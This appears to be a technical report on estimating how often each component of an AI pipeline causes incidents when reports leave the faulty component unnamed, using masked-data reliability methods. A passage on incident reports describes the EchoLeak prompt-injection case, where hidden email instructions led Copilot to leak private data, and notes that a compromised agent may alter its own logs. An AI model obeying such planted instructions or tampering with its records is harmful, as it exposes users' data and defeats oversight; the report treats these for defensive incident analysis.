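# Estimating component incident rates in AI pipelines when reports do not name the component that failed

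## The problem: counting failures without knowing which part failed

A compound AI system, or pipeline, answers a request by combining several components. A common pipeline has a retriever, which looks up documents; a language model, which writes the answer; and a tool caller, which runs searches, calculations or other software for the model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) credits Zaharia and colleagues with identifying, in 2024, the shift from single models to such systems. When a pipeline fails, the user sees only that the product failed. The operator wants to know how often each component is at fault, but incident reports often do not name the one that failed. Reliability engineers have studied the same problem in hardware since the 1980s, under the name "masked failure data".

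A hypothetical pipeline has a retriever, a language model and a tool caller, all of which run on every request. It handles 200,000 requests and has 60 incidents, a rate of 30 per 100,000 requests. Most of the 60 reports record only that the system failed, not which component was responsible, so the three component rates are unknown. If each incident has exactly one responsible component, the three rates must add up to 30 per 100,000, but we cannot infer anything else about them from the total.

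A report may not name the component that failed because the failure raised no error or because its cause is disputed. Paul and Nandy describe a pipeline that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answer quality had dropped from 0.82 to 0.59 out of 1. A rebuild of the search index had changed how the retriever scored documents, so 40% of its top results were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Every health check passed because each one measured a single component's speed, error rate and uptime. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several AI agents share a task, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, and that AI judges given identical inputs can disagree about the cause. Human annotators disagree too. When annotators for the benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) independently labelled the component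 mainly responsible for each failure, their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Several people still need the component rates. The team that maintains the pipeline cannot repair everything at once and wants to start with the component that causes the most incidents. Maintenance crews for military and industrial equipment have long had the same need. *Analysis of reliability using masked system life data* (2009) used masked records from 227 identical radar power supplies to estimate how likely each subassembly was to be the one that had failed. A company that buys its language model from a supplier needs the model's own rate, since a system rate of 30 per 100,000 is consistent with the model causing all of the incidents or none of them. A safety reviewer deciding whether the same tool caller may go into a second product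 needs the tool caller's rate separately from the retriever's.

Testing each component alone would show which one failed, but not how the components perform in the assembled system. Lin, Usher and Guess (1993) point out in *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data* that estimates from whole systems reflect how components perform after assembly and installation, including any damage those steps can cause. Likewise, according to Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) in *SETA*, end-to-end tests of an AI pipeline detect failures without assigning them to a component, while tests of isolated components miss the faults that arise when components interact.

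### The terms

An *incident* is one failure of the whole system that meets a written definition. The analyst counts it once, however many people complain about it. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which the analyst counts incidents, here the number of requests. Counts without exposure can mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed 479 occasions on which driverless test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles driven was about seven times Waymo's (0.593 against 0.083).

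A *component incident rate* is the number of incidents for which a component is responsible, divided by exposure. It applies most easily to a *series system*, which fails as soon as any component fails. An AI pipeline is only roughly a series system, since a good language model can sometimes detect bad retrieval results and still answer correctly. Responsibility can also be unclear. In the case of the rebuilt index, Paul and Nandy hold that no single component was broken and that the interaction between components caused the failure. An analyst needs a written rule for such cases before counting incidents.

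An incident's *candidate set* is the set of components that could have caused it, given the evidence in the report. For example, if a pipeline has a retriever, a language model and a tool caller, and the log shows only that the tool caller did not cause the incident, the candidate set is the retriever and the language model. An incident is *identified* if its candidate set has exactly one component and *masked* if it has two or more. Lin and colleagues used a small simulated data set of 30 failures in three-component systems, of which 20 were identified, 7 had two candidates and 3 had all three.

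Suppose a pipeline has ten incidents in 100,000 requests. Three reports identify the retriever as the component that failed, and one identifies the language model. The other six incidents are masked, meaning that either component could be responsible. The retriever is therefore responsible for at least three incidents and at most nine. Its *bounds*, the lowest and highest rates that the reports allow, are 3 and 9 per 100,000 requests. The language model's bounds are 1 and 7 per 100,000.

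An analyst can get a *point estimate*, a single value for a rate, by adding an assumption about how masking arises. The usual assumption is *symmetric masking*, which means that a given candidate set is equally likely to be reported whichever of its members failed. In the ten-incident case, a retriever failure and a language-model failure would have to be equally likely to be reported as "retriever or language model". The six masked incidents should then divide three to one, as the four identified ones do. That gives the retriever 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 incidents per 100,000 requests and the language model 2.5.

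The estimate of 7.5 is credible only if the assumption of symmetric masking is. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* (Towell, 2026), a technical account of the method, concedes that this is the condition most likely to fail in practice, because partial evidence can make one suspect more plausible than another. If language-model failures are harder to trace than retriever failures, the model's share of the six masked incidents is larger than symmetry implies, and 7.5 is probably too high for the retriever.

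The last term is the *confidence interval*, a range that allows for chance variation in the number of incidents. Masking also produces a range around a rate, so the two ranges are easy to confuse, but they are unrelated.

### Masking and chance

The count of 60 incidents is partly due to chance. With the same underlying rate, the next 200,000 requests to the invented pipeline might bring 52 incidents, or 71. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval for the system rate runs from about 23 to 39 per 100,000 requests. With ten times the data, 600 incidents in 2,000,000 requests, the interval would narrow to about 27.6 to 32.5.

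More data does not reduce the uncertainty caused by masking. Suppose the ten-incident case were ten times larger, with a million requests producing 30 incidents traced to the retriever, 10 traced to the language model and 60 masked. The retriever's bounds would still be 3 and 9 per 100,000. Even a hundredfold increase would not change them, as long as the same share of incidents stayed masked. Narrowing the bounds requires a different kind of evidence, such as a closer investigation of some of the masked incidents.

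Even when masking is symmetric, the analyst sometimes cannot estimate each component's rate. Towell considers two components that always appear together, so that every candidate set contains both or neither. The data then determine only the sum of their rates, and any split of that sum fits equally well. Towell's example is a device with two components on a shared circuit board. If inspection only ever traces failures to the board, the analyst cannot separate the two rates, however many failures are recorded. Given enough failures, the analyst can separate them if closer inspection even occasionally identifies the failed component and symmetry holds.

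Craiu and Duchesne (2004), in *Inference based on the EM algorithm for the competing risks model*, describe a related limit for analysts who do not assume symmetry. If the components' failure rates keep a fixed proportion to one another over time, as constant rates do, and nobody re-examines any masked case, the data cannot determine both the failure rates and the probabilities of masking. The fitting algorithm still converges, so an analyst who runs it once will see an estimate that looks normal. But that estimate is only one of many that fit the data equally well, and which one the algorithm reaches depends on its starting values.

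Towell notes that, for components with constant failure rates, masking affects only how the estimated system rate is divided among the components. The component estimates always add up to the number of failures divided by the total exposure. In simulated data from Lin and colleagues, for example, the three estimates are 0.86, 0.99 and 1.11 failures per unit of time. They sum to 2.96, the same as 30 failures divided by 10.13 units of running time. Every true rate in the simulation was 1, so the individual estimates are somewhat off, and Lin and colleagues put the uncertainty at 20% or more.

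### Where masked data come from

Masked data arise when finding the exact fault takes more time or money than getting the system running again. Lin and colleagues give the example of a technician who traces a fault to a circuit card but not to one of the many components on it. *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo, 2017) describes repairs to computer hard drives in which technicians saved time by replacing every suspect part at once, so nobody could tell afterwards which had failed. In the paper's own data, 172 drives observed over four years, the cause was missing for 38%. Rolling a whole AI pipeline back to last week's version has much the same effect, because it restores service without identifying the component that failed.

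The statistical work began with two-component systems. Miyakawa (1982), in *Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Data in Competing Risks Model*, aimed to estimate each component's failure rate from field records of whole systems. Miyakawa (1984) gave formulas that yield the estimates directly for a two-component series system. Usher and Hodgson (1988), in *Maximum likelihood analysis of component reliability using masked system life-test data*, extended the method to three components with constant failure rates. They called a failure "masked" when cost and the limits of diagnosis leave its cause unknown, and they allowed the possible causes to be any subset of the components. The equations for three components rarely have a simple solution, so they solved them by repeated approximation. Lin and colleagues later reduced the equations to a single fourth-degree equation.

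Most early papers assumed symmetric masking, according to a short history by Rodrigues and colleagues. An exception, *Dependent masking and system life data analysis* (Guttman, Lin and colleagues, 1995), let the chance of masking depend on the true cause in two-component systems. In the same year, prompted by failures of an IBM PS/2 computer, Reiser, Guttman and colleagues developed a method that combines the records with prior beliefs about the rates, in *Bayesian Inference for Masked System Lifetime Data*. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a cause of death is uncertain, though an autopsy can settle some cases. *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures* (1998) showed how to combine a small sample of these definitive diagnoses with the cases that remain masked.

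Most of these methods use how long a system ran before it failed, but a pipeline operator usually has only a count of failed requests. The nearest hardware precedent is *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data*, which uses only whether each system passed or failed. Pipelines also return to service after an incident and fail again. *Estimation of component reliability from superposed renewal processes* (2018) covers such repairable systems, where the number of possible histories grows quickly. Three masked failures in a system of 16 components could have come about in 4,096 ways. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of survival methods, treats masked causes as missing labels and defines a strict form of symmetry, in which the chance of masking depends on neither the true cause nor the time of failure.

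### The gap between hardware and AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied masked-data estimation to incident reports from AI pipelines. The survey by Pan, Hong and Xie extends several classical reliability methods to AI, including failure-mode analysis, accelerated testing and models of recurring events, but not masked-data estimation.

Some existing work comes close to solving this problem. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the vision system of a simulated driverless car, where an error may start in a module or spread to it from an earlier one. The origin of an error is hidden there too, so the method estimates which errors spread. But it needs an error log for every module, which a bare incident report does not provide. Chowdhury and D'Souza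 deliberately disturb a pipeline's inputs and record which components then misbehave. This gives each component a score under the chosen disturbances, not an incident rate in ordinary use.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) used language models to pick the agent responsible for each failure, then tallied the picks over many failures. The tallies were more reliable than the individual picks, and all three methods tested found the agent that made decisive errors most often. But each pick names only one agent, so doubtful picks count as much as certain ones, and the tally doesn't show how much the doubtful picks could change the totals.

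Paul and Nandy come closest to providing the data needed, with 150 incidents from real compound AI systems. They attribute 25.3% of the incidents to retrieval and 20.7% to generation, the step the language model performs. Without a count of requests, these shares cannot be used as incident rates. The study also included only incidents with a documented root cause, so it would under-represent components whose failures are hard to trace.

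## Defining the incident, the component and the exposure

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents: 38 retrieval failures, 31 generation failures, 29 tool failures, 28 orchestration failures (in the software that decides which component runs next) and 24 integration failures (in the hand-over of data between components). Other researchers could count the same reports differently without making a mistake. They might treat a week of bad answers as one incident or as thousands, split retrieval into two components, or blame a model's invented answer on the documents it received. An analyst has to settle these questions in writing before calculating any rates, because every rate depends on them.

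### What counts as one incident

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems editors face in maintaining a public catalogue of harms involving AI, which then held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. Some harms have no clear start or end. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and an editor could record that as one incident or as one per family. Other failures repeat in almost the same form. The editors proposed calling such a repeat a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already in the database.

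The choice between counting entries and counting harms can affect the result more than any change in the system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 database entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 about conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. But the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to at least 10,014, because some of the 2025 entries described many users.

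Pipeline analysts usually choose between counting failed requests and counting episodes. Suppose a bad index rebuild spoils 400 answers before anyone notices. Counting requests gives the retriever 400 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 362 to 441. That interval is too narrow because it assumes independent incidents, and these 400 had a single cause. Counting episodes gives the retriever one incident, with an interval of 0.03 to 5.6, which better reflects how little we can learn about the rate of bad rebuilds from one event. It is usually better to count the episode once and record the number of spoiled answers separately, as a measure of severity.

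The definition also has to cover failures that no user saw. The AI Incident Database includes near misses. Paul and Nandy included incidents that visibly affected users or alerted on-call staff, so a fault that engineers fixed before users noticed could still count. Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking how many events of a given kind occur in a given period among given subjects with a given opportunity for harm. For the invented three-component pipeline, the answer is 60 incidents in 200,000 requests, counting all the reviewer-confirmed wrong or missing answers caused by one fault as a single incident.

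### How finely to divide the system

A component can be any part that does a distinct job. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, for example, treats planning, orchestration and tool use as separate components even when they belong to a single agent.

A finer division gives more specific rates but masks more incidents. If the analyst splits the retriever into a search index and a reranker, which reorders the results, a report that identifies only the retriever no longer shows which component failed. Merging the two has the opposite effect, because an incident masked between them is then attributed to one component. Two parts should have separate rates if a team could repair or replace one without the other and at least some reports show which one failed. If no report does, the analyst should merge them.

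The border between the language model and the tool caller needs careful definition. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) separates calls the model gets wrong, such as calls to a function that doesn't exist, from correct calls that fail because the outside service is down or has changed its format. According to Vinay, developers confuse the two, investigating the outside service when the model wrote a bad call and blaming the model's logic when the service was unstable. One workable rule is to assign malformed calls to the model and failures of correct calls to the tool caller.

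The list of components must also be complete. If a cloud outage can cause an incident but infrastructure is not on the list, the analyst will attribute the incident to a component that is. Paul and Nandy cite an analysis of 705 user-reported failures of open language models, in which 45.7% of the failures began in the environment or infrastructure rather than the model. They excluded incidents with external causes from their own study, unless the system's design had made the problem worse. That is reasonable as long as the system total also excludes those incidents.

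### Whether a pipeline is a series system

Most masked-data methods assume a series system, but an AI pipeline only approximates one. An analyst can check the logs to see how far a given pipeline departs from this assumption.

If a system needs every component to succeed and the components fail independently, its probability of success is the product of the components' probabilities of success, r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses this formula for agents that each pass their output to the next. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that components often do not fail independently, because they share models, data and infrastructure.

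At low failure rates, the product formula gives almost the same system rate as adding the component rates. Three components that each fail on 10 of every 100,000 requests give a system rate of 29.997 per 100,000, compared with 30 by addition. If the failures were independent, the expected number of requests with two failures would be about 0.006 in 200,000. Finding even a few such requests is therefore good evidence that the failures are connected.

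A more serious departure is that components correct one another's errors. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish minor deviations, such as an incomplete search, which later steps can often correct, from the errors that decide the outcome. An operator can measure how often this correction happens by counting the correct final answers among requests where the logs show a component failing. Suppose the retriever returned irrelevant documents on 100 requests, and the language model detected the problem on 60 of them and still answered correctly. The retriever then made 100 errors but caused only 40 incidents. With a language model that corrected fewer errors, the same retriever might have caused 80.

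A component incident rate describes a component within a particular pipeline. The series model still works as a method of accounting for incidents, but it describes poorly how components interact, so the rates alone are not enough to predict the effect of replacing a component.

### Cases that strain the model

An upstream component can return a result that is wrong but correctly formatted. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) points out that a pipeline can keep passing structural checks while the evidence it works from gets worse. In 22% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, output with the wrong meaning passed validation. In one company's system, a scheduled job changed the model that encodes documents for search but not the one that encodes queries, and the bad answers continued for nine days until a user complained. Such cases call for a standard for the content of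 each component's output, not a new component. For example, the standard for a retriever could be that at least one of the top five documents must bear on the question. If the report doesn't show what the retriever returned, both the retriever and the language model remain candidates for the component that failed.

When a checker reviews answers before they go out, an incident happens only if a component makes an error and the checker misses it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes such a step by its catch rate, the share of errors it detects. If the other components make 100 errors per 100,000 requests and the checker catches 70%, 30 incidents remain. The team could halve that number by halving the errors or by raising the catch rate to 85%. The analyst should count the checker as a component, because the team can improve it separately, and should allow each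 incident to have two causes.

When two models answer every request and one correct answer is enough, the analyst should merge them into one component. These redundant models are not in series, because the pair fails only when both are wrong. If each model fails on 1% of requests, independently of the other, both fail on 0.01% of requests. They fail together more often if they share a cause of failure.

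A fault can also lie between two components that both work as designed. In one of Paul and Nandy's integration failures, a confidence threshold of 0.85 picked up a tiny rounding error as it passed between programs written in different languages. A test for exact equality then failed and silently dropped 23% of the results. When Paul and Nandy injected faults of this kind into a test system, checking data types at every hand-over prevented 92% of integration failures. The interface is worth adding as a component because it has its own repair.

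The eleven-day failure that every health check missed is harder to assign to a component. Paul and Nandy's workshop slides place it at the boundary between the retriever and the language model, but their classification puts index drift, the category that fits it best, under retrieval, not integration. Both choices are defensible. In the invented pipeline, which has no separate interface component, such a failure belongs to the retriever because a correct index would have prevented it.

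### Rules for naming the responsible component

Even with a complete log, the responsible component depends on the rule. The *first-mistake rule* blames the component that made the first visible mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* uses a *decisive-error rule*. The annotator labels a wrong action in a failed run a decisive error if they judge that replacing it with a correct one would have made the task succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

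TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, uses a *missed-recovery rule*. Its annotators look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was explicitly responsible for catching an upstream error and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component, because the run was still recoverable until then.

Suppose that in one run, a customer asks whether a purchase made 40 days ago qualifies for a refund. The current policy allows 60 days, and last year's allowed 30.

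1. The tool caller looks up the order. Its first attempt times out, and the second returns the correct date.
2. The retriever returns last year's policy, with the year printed at the top.
3. The language model, which has instructions to reject out-of-date policies, tells the customer that the 30-day limit has passed.

The first-mistake rule assigns the incident to the tool caller, although its timeout did no harm. The decisive-error rule assigns it to the retriever, because retrieving the current policy would have led to the right answer. The missed-recovery rule assigns it to the language model, which ignored the date. If ten of the invented pipeline's 60 incidents followed this pattern, changing the rule would move 5 incidents per 100,000 requests from one component to another.

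The first-mistake rule is easy to apply but a bad guide to repairs. The decisive-error rule identifies a place where a correction would have worked, and later methods such as *CoLFA* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keep it as their target. However, a checker always acts after the error it should catch. If correcting that error would have saved the task, the rule does not blame the checker, however many errors it misses. The missed-recovery rule could instead give a very unreliable retriever an incident rate of zero if a checker came after it. The safest approach is to record every action whose correction would have saved the task, then apply the rule that suits the decision.

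The decisive-error rule has two versions. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* assumes that every action after the corrected one is also made correct. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) corrects one action and reruns the rest of the system unchanged. If the language model would have misread the current policy even if the retriever had returned it, the retriever's error is decisive in the first version but not in the second, because the rerun would still fail. A rerun is closer to what a real repair would achieve, but one may not be enough because a language model's output varies. The invented pipeline uses the rerun version.

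### Incidents with several causes

In the refund example, both errors were necessary for the failure, so correcting either the retrieval or the model's reading of it would have produced the right answer. Each error can also be sufficient by itself. Suppose the retriever returns the old 30-day policy and the tool caller wrongly reports that the purchase was 70 days ago. Correcting only one error would not get the customer a refund, because either the old policy or the wrong date is enough to rule it out. Since no single correction would fix the outcome, no component is responsible under the definition in *Who Broke the System?*

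Wang and colleagues deal with such cases by choosing the correction that would reduce the failure most. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' disclosures about AI, instead divides each incident's weight equally among the companies responsible, so that the incident still counts once. Equal shares keep the total right but mislead anyone planning repairs. If an incident required both of two errors, fixing either component would have prevented it entirely, but if either error was enough to cause it, fixing only one component would not have prevented it.

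An analyst can give joint causes their own category, such as "retriever and tool caller together". The analyst should not record a joint cause as an ordinary candidate set of two, because such a set means that only one of the two components was responsible and it is not known which. To keep the arithmetic simple, this report assigns each of the invented pipeline's 60 incidents to exactly one component.

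Even when the log is complete, competent people sometimes disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark the steps that caused failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one analyst might expect the system to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code.

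These figures probably overstate the disagreement about components. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and two experts who mark different steps may still blame the same component. In and colleagues also deliberately gave them no guiding perspective, so an operator without a written rule might get similar results. Even with written guidelines, the annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed, so each failure has a single label that doesn't show whether they had been unsure.

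More logging will not settle this kind of disagreement, though a clearer rule might. The analyst can keep both components in the candidate set but should mark the incident as disputed rather than untraced, because an untraced incident needs more evidence.

### What the 150 incidents represent

Paul and Nandy took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers classified each incident independently. Their agreement reached 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, after two rounds of reconciliation, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they agreed at first.

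The shares also depend on the rule used to assign responsibility. The 31 generation failures include about 12 in which the model invented content after receiving noisy context. Paul and Nandy say that generation failures often stem from poor retrieval. If all 12 did, the decisive-error rule could reassign them to retrieval, which would then have 50 incidents instead of 38, while generation would have 19 instead of 31. Retrieval's share of all incidents would rise from a quarter to a third.

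Selection is a larger problem. Every incident in the study had a documented root cause, so the shares may not describe masked incidents. Paul and Nandy call orchestration failures the hardest to diagnose, which suggests that many never get a documented cause. Orchestration caused 28 of the study's incidents, a published share of 18.7%. If there was one untraced incident for every incident in the study, orchestration's share of all 300 could be anywhere from 9% (if it caused none of the untraced ones) to 59% (if it caused them all).

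### Choosing the denominator

All three components of the invented pipeline run on every request, so their rates have the same denominator. In many real pipelines, a component runs on only some requests. Suppose the tool caller ran on 50,000 of the 200,000 requests and was responsible for 15 incidents. Its rate would be 7.5 per 100,000 requests to the system, or 30 per 100,000 requests that used it.

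The rate per system request measures how much the tool caller contributes to the pipeline's failures, and component rates add up to the system rate only when they are all expressed per system request. The rate per use is better for estimating how often the tool caller would fail in another product. If that product used the tool caller on 90% of requests and conditions were otherwise the same, the analyst would expect 27 incidents per 100,000 requests.

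Loops complicate the count further. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* considers two agents that must both be correct in each of K rounds, so the workflow's reliability is (r₁r₂)^K. If each agent is right 99.9% of the time, the workflow fails on about 0.2% of requests with one round and 1% with five. An update that makes the agents loop more often could raise the incident rate per request even if neither agent gets worse, so the logs should record the number of calls as well as requests.

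Some faults don't scale with requests. For example, doubling traffic does not double the number of index rebuilds, so the rate of bad rebuilds per request falls as traffic grows, even if the rebuilds are no safer. Incidents per rebuild is the more useful measure for that fault.

### Unreported incidents

Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts combine how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Driverless cars in California offer a rare chance to separate these factors, because companies testing there must report every collision and the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those collision reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage. The correlation between the monthly counts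 was only 0.12. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since few minor collisions make the news, but the media reports alone would still have been a poor guide to how the number of collisions changed.

Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall. The fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.27), but testing for it required mileage data.

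In a pipeline, a component's reported rate equals its true rate multiplied by the share of its incidents that someone reports. If that share is the same for every component, the reported rates are too low but correctly ranked, but the share probably differs. Paul and Nandy found that silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Suppose a retriever and a tool caller each cause 40 incidents. Users report only a quarter of the retriever's, because they produce plausible wrong answers, and three-quarters of the tool caller's, because they produce error messages. The reports will show 10 retriever incidents and 30 tool-caller incidents, so the tool caller will appear to fail three times as often.

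Bounds cover only reported incidents, so they give no protection against underreporting. The only remedy is to look for unreported failures, for example by reviewing a random sample of answers, which takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If each incident spoils one answer, a reviewer of the invented pipeline would have to read about 3,300 answers to find one failure at the reported rate. A review of 2,000 answers that found no failures would put a 95% upper limit of about 150 per 100,000 on the true rate. That is five times the reported rate, so the review could not rule out that most incidents go unreported.

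## Turning logs and reports into sets of suspected components

Once the definitions are written, the analyst lists the components that could have caused each incident. The length of the list depends mostly on which records were saved. A complaint about a wrong refund doesn't rule out any component by itself, but if the retrieved documents are attached, the analyst may be able to rule out the retriever quickly.

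### What reports and logs record

Public accounts of an incident rarely show which part failed. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) inferred from public information that the software around the language model did not filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output. The model either failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request or recognised them and complied anyway. The public advisories omit the evidence needed to distinguish these explanations, so the input filter, the model and the output filter all stay in the candidate set.

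Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact version of the model and system, the tools involved and a redacted log. Developers would keep the full record for investigators, including the inputs and outputs of every component and a log of changes between versions. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database contain almost none of this.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose a more detailed list of what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain. The list separates the tools an agent could have used from those it called, and includes the arguments and responses of each call. A tool that never ran cannot have caused the incident, so it can be left out of the candidate set. The list also includes tamper-resistant logs, because a compromised agent may alter its own records. In a security incident,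 a log entry that a component wrote about itself is therefore weak evidence for ruling that component out.

Official reports add little. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2025 the European Commission issued draft guidance and a draft template for these reports. On 4 November 2025 it published a separate template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A draft of the related code of practice called for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what evidence to use.

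The first report of an incident may also come before the cause is known. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An analyst using such reports should date each candidate set and revise it when a later report comes in.

California's law on frontier models allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Developers and members of the public file these reports confidentially. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries, and the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, keeps trade secrets out of them. Outsiders probably cannot build candidate sets from these summaries. Neither law would normally cover an ordinary wrong answer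 from a pipeline, so the operator's own logs are the main source.

Those logs may lack the necessary details or be deleted too soon. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months but prescribes no fields for tool calls or for tasks handed from one agent to another. Amendments have also deferred the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Commercial retention periods can be much shorter than six months. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If an incident is discovered after the log has been deleted, every component stays in the suspected set.

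Many logs record what each component produced but not what it received. If a model gives an outdated refund limit, its answer looks the same whether it misread the current policy or correctly read an old one. Who&When, the benchmark of 184 failed runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, has this gap. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from the outputs alone. For the invented pipeline, a useful log would include the documents as the model received them, each tool request and response, and the model's full prompt.

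### Building the set

The procedure puts the burden of proof on removal:

1. Start with every component on the written list.
2. Remove a component if the log shows that it did not run on the request.
3. Remove a component if the log holds its output and a reviewer finds that output correct.
4. Keep all the others, and note the evidence for each removal.

Suppose a customer asks the invented pipeline how much they will be refunded for a cancelled order, and the answer is wrong. The retrieved documents in the log include the current refund policy, so the reviewer removes the retriever from the candidate set. The log does not contain the order details that the tool caller fetched, so the tool caller and the language model both remain. A week later, someone finds the missing response in the payment service's records, and the details were correct. The reviewer then removes the tool caller, leaving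 only the language model, and the incident is now identified.

A missing log entry rules out a component only if the log would have recorded that component running. Some operators save full logs for only a sample of requests, so for the other requests a missing entry doesn't show whether the component ran. In the invented pipeline, all three components run on every request, so step 2 never removes any of them.

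Step 3 needs a standard for the content of each component's output, such as the previous section's rule that at least one of the top five documents must be relevant to the question. The language model needs a different test because it writes the final answer, which is wrong in nearly every incident. Its output counts as correct if the answer follows from the instructions, documents and tool results the model received. A reviewer needs the model's complete input to apply this test.

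Several common observations do not justify removing a component from the suspected set. A search that returned no error message may still have returned the wrong documents, as in the eleven-day failure that every health check missed. A component's good record over the past year is weak evidence that it worked on the one request that failed. Suspicion of one component does not clear another, because an odd-looking tool response may have done no harm.

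Sometimes the procedure removes every component and leaves an empty set. This means that the list of components or the standards for their output are incomplete. For example, Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which each component performs as expected and the failure comes from the interaction between components. The analyst should revisit the written definitions and perhaps add the interface between two components to the list. Dropping the incident would make the estimated system rate too low.

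A rerun can supply evidence that the log lacks. The reviewer replaces the retrieved documents with correct ones, changes nothing else, and runs the rest of the pipeline again. If the answer is still wrong over several runs, the reviewer can remove the retriever from the set of suspected components. If the answer becomes right, and correcting an earlier component's output would not have had the same effect, the retriever is the responsible component under the invented pipeline's rule.

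*CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents that learn from their failures, uses reruns in this way where feasible. It varies the model, its instructions and the tools separately, and assigns the label "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause. Otherwise the system might train its model to work around a broken tool instead of getting the tool repaired.

### Extra suspects and missing culprits

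Leaving the responsible component out of a candidate set is a much worse error than including components that had nothing to do with the incident.

Suppose a pipeline has 20 incidents in 100,000 requests. The retriever caused 12 and the language model caused 8, though the analyst doesn't know this. From the logs, the analyst can attribute 8 incidents to the model but can only narrow the other 12 to "retriever or model". The retriever's rate is then between 0 and 12 per 100,000 requests and the model's is between 8 and 20, and both ranges contain the true rate.

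If a cautious reviewer adds the tool caller to the 12 masked sets, the bounds for the retriever and the model stay the same. The tool caller's upper bound rises from 0 to 12, which makes its range uninformative but still correct, because the range includes the true rate of 0.

A hasty reviewer instead removes the retriever from 5 of the 12 sets because the search raised no error. Those 5 incidents are then attributed to the model alone. The retriever's bounds become 0 and 7, and the model's become 13 and 20. Neither range contains the true count, but both look better than before because they are narrower. Collecting more incidents would not reveal the mistake if the reviewer kept making it. An analyst who suspects such errors can widen the bounds to allow for them, but needs some idea of how often they occur.

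Wider sets give looser bounds on each component's incident rate. If every set contained every component, each component's bounds would run from zero to the full system rate. The aim is therefore to remove every component that the evidence rules out and keep the rest.

### How well automated attribution works

Going through logs by hand is slow, and since 2025 many research groups have tried using language models instead. TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, comes closest to an operator's situation because it records inputs as well as outputs. It has 220 failed runs from three systems: one that assembles a new team of agents for each task, one with a fixed team under a central planner, and one that edits software. Static methods read a finished run without rerunning anything, and the best one in the benchmark lets a language model look up individual steps before it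 answers.

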